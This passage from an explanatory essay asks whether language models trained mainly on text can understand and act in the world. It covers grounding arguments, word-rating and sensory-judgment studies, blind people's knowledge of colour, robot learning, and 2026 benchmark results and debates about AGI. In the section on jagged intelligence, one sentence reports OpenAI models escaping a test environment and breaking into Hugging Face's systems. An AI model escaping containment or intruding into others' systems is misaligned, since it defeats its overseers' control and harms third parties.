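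Dreyfus and Fjelland would say that such a person still has a body, a childhood and a place in a culture, which they think understanding requires. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus held that people have the concept of a hammer or a chair only because they grew up handling such things among others who used them. If that is right, a system trained only on text would lack the skill of hammering and would also not fully understand the word "hammer", however well it used the word. Text cannot teach people to ride a bicycle, but that does not establish this larger claim about understanding, since someone can understand what a bicycle is without being able to ride one.

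## What text conveys about the senses and manual skill

Dreyfus's doubt about the word "hammer" concerns what philosophers and psychologists call grounding, the connection between words and the things, sensations or actions they refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared an ungrounded system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. The learner could go from one definition to the next forever without finding out what any of the words referred to.

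### The octopus on the cable

The best-known modern version of the objection is in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

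The octopus copes with small talk. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks B how well it works. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, though some vague praise may be enough to fool A. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, and the octopus has no idea what to suggest.

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The intention usually concerns something outside language, such as a bear. They argue that a learner whose data contain only expressions cannot work out the intentions, however many expressions it sees. They allow a partial exception for computer programs that come with tests, because a test specifies the output for a given input and so gives the learner some information about what the program does.

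The bear example is a poor test of what text can teach, because the octopus has read only the messages of two people who had no reason to discuss bears. Language models have read survival guides, and a current chatbot would give A sensible advice, probably starting with not fighting the bear. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot is only repeating other people's advice without knowing what a bear is. But they chose the example to show that the octopus's answers would reveal its lack of understanding, and if a chatbot can give good advice without understanding, its answers don't reveal that lack.

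Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the definition instead. They think much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts. This is plausible for "mortgage" or "square root", which nobody learns by being shown an example, but less so for "red" or "itchy". *Language writ large* takes a position in between. It accepts that language models have no grounding in the senses or in movement, but suggests that constraints built into human language may account for some of the coherence of their answers when they are trained on enough of it.

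Argument alone may not settle this. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) proposes comparing the concepts of systems that have grounding with those of systems that lack it. If nobody can measure a difference, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for this question.

### Too narrow a channel

In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argue that text conveys too little. They write that every way of representing the world leaves something out, and that language is good at naming separate objects and their relations but bad at describing irregular shapes, the brushwork of a painting or the movements of a surfer. They add that reading a score is different from hearing the music, and that both are different from being able to play it.

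Readers fill the gaps in a text with what they already know. "The box was in the pen" makes sense to a reader who knows that a playpen can hold a box and an ink pen can't. Browning and LeCun grant that predicting text forces a model to learn real skills, such as explaining a joke, and gives it "some genuine understanding". But they compare it to the understanding of students who have picked up their professor's jargon, and they conclude that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence".

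Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models could remember only about a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. Current models can process whole books and solve advanced mathematical problems, so those were limits of the models of the time, not of language.

Text can also convey a great deal through sheer quantity, even if each sentence carries little information. One estimate puts the text used to train GPT-3 at 20,000 years of human reading. But more reading helps only with things that writers have put into words, and hardly anyone has described how their ankles move when they surf.

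### Rating 4,442 words

Psychologists can measure part of what is missing by asking people to rate words, for example by how much they experience a flower through smell, and comparing the ratings with a model's. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this with about 4,442 English words and two existing sets of human ratings.

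In the first set, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced each thing through six kinds of perception, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers then asked the same questions of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, which learned from text, and of GPT-4 and Gemini, which also trained on images.

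The models replied that they had no bodies and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experienced each thing. The study therefore tests a model's knowledge of human experience and leaves open whether a model has any experience of its own.

To compare the ratings, the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the words. With n words and no ties, it is

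ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people rank five words by smell as coffee, rose, soap, chair, justice, and a model ranks them as rose, coffee, chair, soap, justice. Four words are one place off, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

The next table includes some figures from an earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*.

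| What people rated | GPT-3.5's correlation with people | GPT-4's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad the thing is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How concrete it is | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the earlier version, the median correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.64 for qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, and 0.35 for those that were. For GPT-4 the medians were 0.77 and 0.57.

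A correlation of 0.58 is hard to judge on its own, because people disagree with each other too. The researchers therefore tested whether each model differed from individual raters more than the raters differed from each other. They found no evidence of a larger difference in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six such results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

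Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons why movement came out worst. People may seldom write about how they move, or learning about movement may require experiencing it. The ratings alone do not show which explanation is right.

### Did images help?

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely related to sight. The strength of that relationship explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. The match for touch also improved, which makes sense because people can often see that something is rough.

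This pattern suggests that images helped, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has never disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on text, did about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusions, but it is evidence that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images. (DeepSeek's training text may have included some answers from models that had learned from images.) *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that larger GPT models came closer to human ratings. It also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on sound as well as text and images. Even the best of these models differed from people more than people differed from each other.

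A weak match might also mean that a model has the information but doesn't use the rating scale as people do. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a paper on ratings for ambiguous words, cites recent work in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. The extra training contained only numbers, with no smells or textures, so more text seems able to close a good part of the gap.

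Rating scales can also hide a gap between models and people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts such as justice. When people list whatever properties of these concepts come to mind, they often mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. No model's lists had a correlation above 0.37 with the human pattern, though agreement between groups of people was above 0.9. The models came closer when asked for ratings, so they apparently contain more information about what a concept feels like than their lists show.

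### Musical notes and colour codes

Another test is to have models rate how similar two sensations are. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues did this with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), which covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and the sound of musical instruments. The models received each sensation as text, for example a colour as the code web designers use, along with three sample ratings. The researchers then compared the models' ratings with people's.

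GPT-4's ratings matched people's best for pitch, with a correlation of 0.92 with the human average, and for colour, at 0.89. Loudness was about as good. Correlations were at most 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for instruments. For pitch and consonants, the researchers could also compare two halves of the human group. Those correlations were 0.90 and 0.46, so GPT-4 matched the human average about as well as the two halves matched each other.

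The models also picked up a peculiarity of hearing. Notes generally sound less alike the further apart they are, but two notes an octave apart sound oddly similar. On the usual scale, a note with frequency f has the pitch number

p = 12 × log₂(f/440) + 69

so 440 hertz is note 69 and 880 hertz is note 81, exactly 12 semitones higher. The models' ratings fell with distance and then jumped at 12 semitones, as people's do.

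This doesn't require hearing, because textbooks explain that doubling a frequency raises a note by an octave and that the two notes sound alike. A colour code such as #FF0000, pure red, is also informative by itself, because it specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce. A model can compare two codes by arithmetic. No equivalent code exists for the sound of an oboe, and the match was worst for instruments. The high correlations still show that text conveys how sensations relate to each other, at least where people have measured and written about the relations.

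Some of what the models learned comes from particular languages. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in Russian to name 330 colours, it divided the blues roughly as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes were the same as in English. In the English test, turquoise was GPT-4's most common answer for 46 of the colours, but people's most common answer for only 15.

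Marjieh and colleagues found no special benefit from training on images. Compared with the average of the older models, GPT-4's correlation rose by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for both pitch and taste, which a model can hardly learn from pictures. They attribute the gains to its richer training text. Their result doesn't directly contradict that of Xu and colleagues, because rating how visual a flower is differs from comparing two colour codes. Settling the matter would require training two copies of one model, one with images and one without, which neither group could do.

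### What people born blind know about appearance

John Locke told the story of a blind man who said he finally understood that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant to show that words cannot replace the experience of colour. People blind from birth offer a way to test how much words can convey about colour.

Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has run several such tests. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35 people. They asked participants to rank animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

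This was surprising, because colour is the easiest of these to put into words. Sighted people readily say that elephants are grey but struggle to describe an elephant's shape. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Their errors suggested that they had inferred each animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, a blind person who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and a shape somewhat like a bird's.

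A later study from the group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found the same division between facts and understanding. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups knew that two bananas probably have the same colour, that two stop signs do too because their colour has a purpose, and that two cars may well differ. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects and gave similar explanations.

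So language can convey an understanding of why things have the colours they do, even to someone who has never seen colour and has missed some of the simple facts about it. This counts against the view that a learner without the relevant sense picks up only disconnected phrases. But blind people have handled cats, heard birds and moved around among objects, so they do not learn from text alone. A language model, by contrast, has read thousands of times that bananas are yellow but has no experience of handling them.

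Neither these studies nor the ratings tell us whether Locke's blind man, or a chatbot, could know what scarlet looks like.

### Chatbots in a biology laboratory

Knowing about sensations is also different from having manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether chatbots could help beginners with laboratory work, which partly depends on manual skill. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience.

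The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave them five tasks chosen to model a kind of work that worries biosecurity experts. Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group any techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

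The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These are too few successes to show whether the models helped. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

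After seeing the data, the researchers therefore made a second estimate by combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. People with language models also got further through the tasks on average, even when they did not finish. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit and some harm.

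Before the trial, the researchers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core sequence. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with completion rates this low would have detected the effect only about a third of the time.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text does. This fits the idea that text leaves out much of what manual work requires. But some of the participants' difficulties weren't manual. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, though text could have supplied the right ones.

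Many beginners can evidently acquire a supposedly tacit skill from text, videos and their own practice. In the study, 55% of the internet group and 69% of those with language models managed to grow cells. Experts had thought this would be difficult without a teacher, because it takes careful handling and a trained eye.

Both groups in the trial could read the internet, so it measured how much a chatbot adds to that, not how much text can teach. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them. Newer models might help beginners more.

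### A language model that sets the exercises

A language model can also contribute to a physical skill by specifying what another program should practise. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores each moment of practice. Writing a good one is difficult, as Randløv and Alstrøm found when their simulated cyclist rode in circles to collect rewards.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions. GPT-4 received a short description of a task and the simulator's code, with the original reward function removed. It wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and a separate neural network, the controller, trained with each one. GPT-4 then received statistics from the best candidate's training and wrote improved versions. After several rounds, its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A controller trained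 with one of GPT-4's reward functions learned to make a simulated hand spin a pen between its fingers.

Skills learned in simulation often fail on a real robot because no simulator is exact. In *DrEureka* (2024), much the same team also used GPT-4 to help transfer skills from simulation to real robots. One task was to make a dog-sized, four-legged robot balance and walk on an inflated yoga ball.

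1. The researchers described the task to GPT-4 and told it to favour safe, smooth movements, since a controller may otherwise learn violent ones that work only in simulation.
2. GPT-4 wrote reward functions as computer code, and controllers practised with them in the simulator as in Eureka.
3. The program took the best controller and changed the simulated physics, such as the friction or the strength of the motors, to find out how far each could vary before the robot failed.
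4. GPT-4 used these limits to choose a range for each physical quantity.
5. A new controller practised in many simulated worlds, each with values drawn at random from those ranges, so that it could not rely on any particular value.
6. The researchers loaded the controller onto the real robot, which walked on a real ball without any further training.

A simplified reward function, with invented numbers, might be

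reward = 2 × e^(−5 × tilt²) − 0.1 × change

where tilt is the robot's lean in radians and change measures how abruptly the motor commands differ from those a moment earlier. A robot that leans by 0.1 radians and moves smoothly, with a change of 1, gets 1.80. If it holds the same posture by jerking its legs, with a change of 10, it gets only 0.90. At a lean of 0.5 radians, smooth movement earns 0.47. The formula rewards staying upright and calm, but contains nothing about which leg to move when the ball rolls left.

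The controller learned that part from a huge number of simulated attempts. GPT-4 never controlled the legs, and the finished controller runs without it. Text did contribute, because GPT-4 had learned from it how to program and, for example, that grass and pavement differ in friction. Human engineers had been writing reward functions for years before Eureka, so a person could replace GPT-4 in this process, but nobody could replace the simulated practice.

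Eureka and DrEureka support a limited version of the claim that text is enough. A model that learned mainly from text can organise the training of a skill that no text describes, if somebody supplies a simulator. DrEureka's simulator could not reproduce how the ball's soft surface bounces, and the robot still succeeded. An inaccurate simulator is less likely to be good enough for tasks such as tying a shoelace, which depend on how soft materials bend.

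### Robots that learned from text, images and demonstrations

In other robots, a network derived from a language model moves the limbs. These networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and output movements.

Google DeepMind's RT-2 (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) is a simple example. The researchers started with a network already trained on text and images from the web, and represented each movement of a robot arm as a string of eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether to stop, the next three give the change in the hand's position, three more give its rotation, and the last opens or closes the gripper. All but the first run from 0 to 255. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each unit of position would stand for about 0.8 millimetres. The network then learned to predict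 these numbers just as a language model predicts words.

The examples came from people operating robots by remote control. Google had recorded about 130,000 such demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The researchers kept training the network on the web data alongside these examples so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned from that data.

RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for an earlier model that had learned from the same demonstrations without the web data. It could also follow instructions that had no counterpart in the demonstrations. When asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, for example, it chose a rock. This would have surprised Dreyfus, but he could still object that picking up a rock takes much less skill than driving in a nail.

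RT-2 could not drive in a nail, because the web data gave it no new movements. The researchers write that its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot demonstrations, though it learned to apply them to new things.

Later models also combine robot data with text and images, in different proportions. Google trained its Gemini Robotics models (2025) on thousands of hours of remote-controlled demonstrations, as well as the text and images used to train Gemini. The company Physical Intelligence trained *π0.5* (2025) to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, along with recordings from other kinds of robot, images with text from the web, and spoken guidance from people. Without the web data, the robot was noticeably worse at following instructions about unfamiliar types of object, but did about as well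 on ordinary household tasks.

Practice teaches robots things that text and demonstrations don't. For a later version, *π*0.6* (2025), the company let robots attempt tasks such as making espresso and folding boxes, with people stepping in to correct them, and trained the model on the outcomes. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the robots' completions per hour and roughly halved their failures.

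### Evidence from 2026

*EgoScale*, a 2026 Nvidia project, trained a vision-language-action model on more than 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, along with records of the wearers' hand movements. With more hours of video, the model predicted hand movements better, and better predictions went with better performance on a real robot hand. Its average success rate was 54% higher than that of a model that skipped this stage. If the network had already learned from text how hands move, the video should have made much less difference.

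*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* argues that vision-language-action models cope well with new objects and instructions but poorly with movements they have not practised. The researchers therefore built a robot model called DreamZero on a network trained to generate video instead of one trained mainly on images and text. It predicts what the next moments will look like and the movements that would bring them about. In their tests on real robots, it did more than twice as well on new tasks and in new surroundings as the best vision-language-action models.

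Nvidia sells the chips and software that such models run on, and each team chose its own tasks, so other laboratories may not get gains of the same size. No study measures text's contribution as a percentage, because a sentence and an hour of folding laundry have no common unit. But experiments that add or remove one kind of data have fairly consistent results. Web text and images mostly help a robot work out what an instruction refers to and which object to use. The robot learns most of its movement from demonstrations, video and practice.

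This division also suggests why adding images to a language model does not solve the problem of manual skill. A photograph or video of someone threading a needle does not show how hard the fingers press, and a robot usually has to find the right pressure by trial and error.

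## The broad abilities of the 2026 models

Developers have added other things to text besides images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, Astra combines years of research with heavy investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a network learns to predict text and other data. Alignment here means training the model to do what its users intend.

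### How developers make a leading model

Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that companies pretrain models on web pages, books, transcripts of online videos and whatever other text they can get. Developers then teach the network to hold a conversation and follow instructions, partly by paying people to choose the best of several answers. Mitchell writes that after this extra training, ChatGPT and similar programs are "not simply language models".

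Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a programming problem and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. A simplified version of a method that DeepSeek published in 2024 subtracts this average from each score, giving each success +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program uses these values to make the tokens in successful solutions more probable and those in failed solutions less probable.

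If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving the problem fails all eight times in 10% of cases, but a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance does so in 99%. Pretraining therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed sometimes. AlphaZero could start from random moves because its opponent played just as badly, so it won some games from the beginning.

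Developers also train models to use tools over long sequences of actions. The model writes a command, for example to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software, called a harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next command, and this cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

The phrase "learning correlations from text" describes only pretraining, and only loosely, since the data can include images. When a model edits a program, runs it and earns a reward only if the program works, it learns from the effects of its own actions, which Pearl would call interventions. OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

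Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's ability came from each stage, but older models give some idea. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that applying only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model raised its success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning produces such gains mainly by making models reliable at things they could already do occasionally. Given many attempts per problem, pretrained models solved at least as many problems as versions with reinforcement learning. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, so a low success rate can hide a good deal of ability. Both studies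 used much weaker models than Astra, and longer training on harder tasks may add abilities that pretraining did not supply.

### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems, which can take specialists weeks to solve. Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check.

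When Epoch launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on these 43, missing one problem, and had then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI.

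OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so a sceptic might want other evidence. Some comes from problems that had no known answer for a model to copy. For example, Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers.

A program can check results in mathematics, though, as it can in chess, so great progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about fields where nobody can write such a program.

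### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come with no instructions, so a player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The test comes from ARC Prize, a foundation François Chollet co-founded. People can solve all the games. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline, so a player who wins but wastes actions gets less credit.

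ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem with the standard harness about five weeks earlier. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. When the record of a game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of dropping it.

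| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and older material summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is an enormous improvement. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made it too.

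The Next Web's headline goes too far in the other direction. The harness contained no knowledge of the games, and the same two changes got Sol to only 38.3% on the public set. A person playing one of these games can remember what she was thinking a minute ago, so letting a model keep its reasoning seems reasonable. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and a shared harness makes it easier to compare companies.

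The number of actions matters more for Chollet's definition, which rewards learning from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With OpenAI's memory management and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

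But the count leaves out everything Astra read and practised before the game began, which should also be included under Chollet's definition. A person brings years of experience to the games too, but far less text and probably far fewer puzzles. The result shows that Astra can learn a small new world quickly, but its training as a whole still requires a huge amount of data.

Astra's notes are also relevant to whether such systems have world models. In one game it recorded a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, and then shorten the first to length 1. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for combat and for moving guards. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This gave the model a way to find out when it had misunderstood a rule, which the planetary orbits network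 never had.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The computer scientist Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test measures only one part of AGI, how well a system adapts to new problems. He doubts that any single test could measure all of AGI.

### Research without an answer key

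Research requires judgements that no answer key can supply. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

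These are only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. But the cases suggest that a model can write and run experiments competently and still fail to produce research that a specialist would accept. FrontierMath could not have shown this, because somebody had already chosen its questions and knew what would count as an answer.

Companies' own accounts of newer models are more impressive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it so that a program can check every step. One of the company's engineers asked the model to build an operating system from an empty folder. More than 1,000 copies of the model worked for eight days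 and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Anthropic chose these examples, and we don't know how many attempts failed. But independent tests confirm that the model is strong. It came first on a combined index of difficult tests, scoring 65 points against a median of 40 for comparable models. Each task took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

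Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on the same index twelve days earlier, with 59 points. Franzen (2026) notes in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that it still trailed several rivals on professional tasks. It led on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with just 53.9%.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature* by four academics at the University of California, San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues that machines had reached human-level intelligence before any of these models came out. They require both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, unlike the narrow ability of a calculator or a chess program. Depth means doing well in each domain.

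They hold machines to the same standard of general intelligence as people, who don't have to be perfect or better than everyone else to meet it. They also reject the objection that language models are limited to words, because they regard language as humanity's most powerful way of capturing knowledge about reality.

Their claim is about performance, so if they are right, language models have general intelligence however they acquired it, and the chess program is useful only as a contrast. The commentary therefore accepts step 3 of the chess argument, that machines don't need human methods, without using chess to predict anything. It does not prove the claim about text, because the models they judged had also learned from rewards and human feedback.

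Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine, and the same could be said of other skills. This is a good reason to test machines more widely than people, but it is not a reason to dismiss the results of a machine that passes the wider tests.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a looser claim when the company launched Astra on 3 September. Axios reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI and that he ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

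OpenAI's charter sets a more definite standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Puzzle games cannot show that a model meets this standard. OpenAI's test for it, GDPval, compares models with professionals on tasks from their jobs. However, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra. Brockman also had a product to sell, so his opinion adds little to the test results.

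### Salvaggio's reply: acting as if

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects the commentary's whole approach. He equates it with functionalism, the theory that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He argues that engineers design language models to produce text that looks like the product of thought, so using that appearance as evidence that the models think is circular. A model that passes a bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but concluding that it does know the law requires a further inference.

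The charge of circularity is fair against tests of whether a machine's conversation seems human. It is weaker against ARC-AGI-3 or a new theorem, where a model gets no credit for sounding clever. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same reasoning applies to a game that a model has won or a proof that a program has checked.

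He is more persuasive about writing meant to convey the writer's own experience. He asks how well a model would have to function to behave as if it had felt a police baton on its back. A model might describe the blow accurately without having felt it. Like Denning's point about how music feels to a violinist, this objection is about experience, so higher test scores would not refute it.

### Jagged intelligence

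Mitchell, unlike Salvaggio, mostly argues from performance. She uses "jagged intelligence" to describe uneven ability. A person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar kinds, but a language model may solve one kind and fail at a similar one.

She illustrates this with a study by researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but subtracting them gives 185. The models in the study did much worse on problems with such irrelevant details than on the same problems without them.

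A remark about size should make no difference to a model that has learned what addition is for, but the extra number in it will mislead a model that has learned that numbers in a word problem usually go into the calculation. The experiment is therefore a good test of what a model has learned. However, the models it tested are now old, and a failure by one of them is no evidence that Astra would fail too.

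Mitchell's criticisms of the tests have held up better. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, and GPT-4 did far worse on programming problems published after its training data ended. A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. A network that classified skin lesions, like the one the Susskinds admired, tended to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors often measure the lesions that worry them. Exams designed for people may also overstate a model's ability, because a model can memorise far more text than a person can.

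Some of these objections don't apply to ARC-AGI-3, because it uses unpublished games and records every action. But developers knew what the games were like and could have trained their models on similar ones, which would raise their scores more than their general ability.

Mitchell also attributes jaggedness to a deeper difference in method: people seek information, intervene in the world, have bodies and care about what happens to them, whereas a language model passively predicts tokens. Part of this explanation no longer describes the leading models. Astra had to seek information and intervene to win unfamiliar games. It still has no body, and nothing in those results suggests that it cares about anything.

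She also mentions the view that language models are cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, that let people use knowledge others have accumulated. This view is illuminating for a chatbot answering questions, but it is harder to apply to agents that pursue a goal for days, or to the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

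### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun has moved from denying that machines are near general intelligence to questioning the concept itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun (2026), ask whether even people are truly general. They conclude that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI, and would rather see AI specialise.

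Chess gives some reason to doubt that people are as general as they seem. Before computers, grandmasters seemed to show how far human thought could go, but engines have since shown that people are rather bad at chess. We may similarly overestimate how general we are because we mostly compare ourselves with each other. Still, a person can learn to cook, negotiate and play the violin, and a chess engine can do none of these. We can call people "general" in this sense without meaning that they can do everything.

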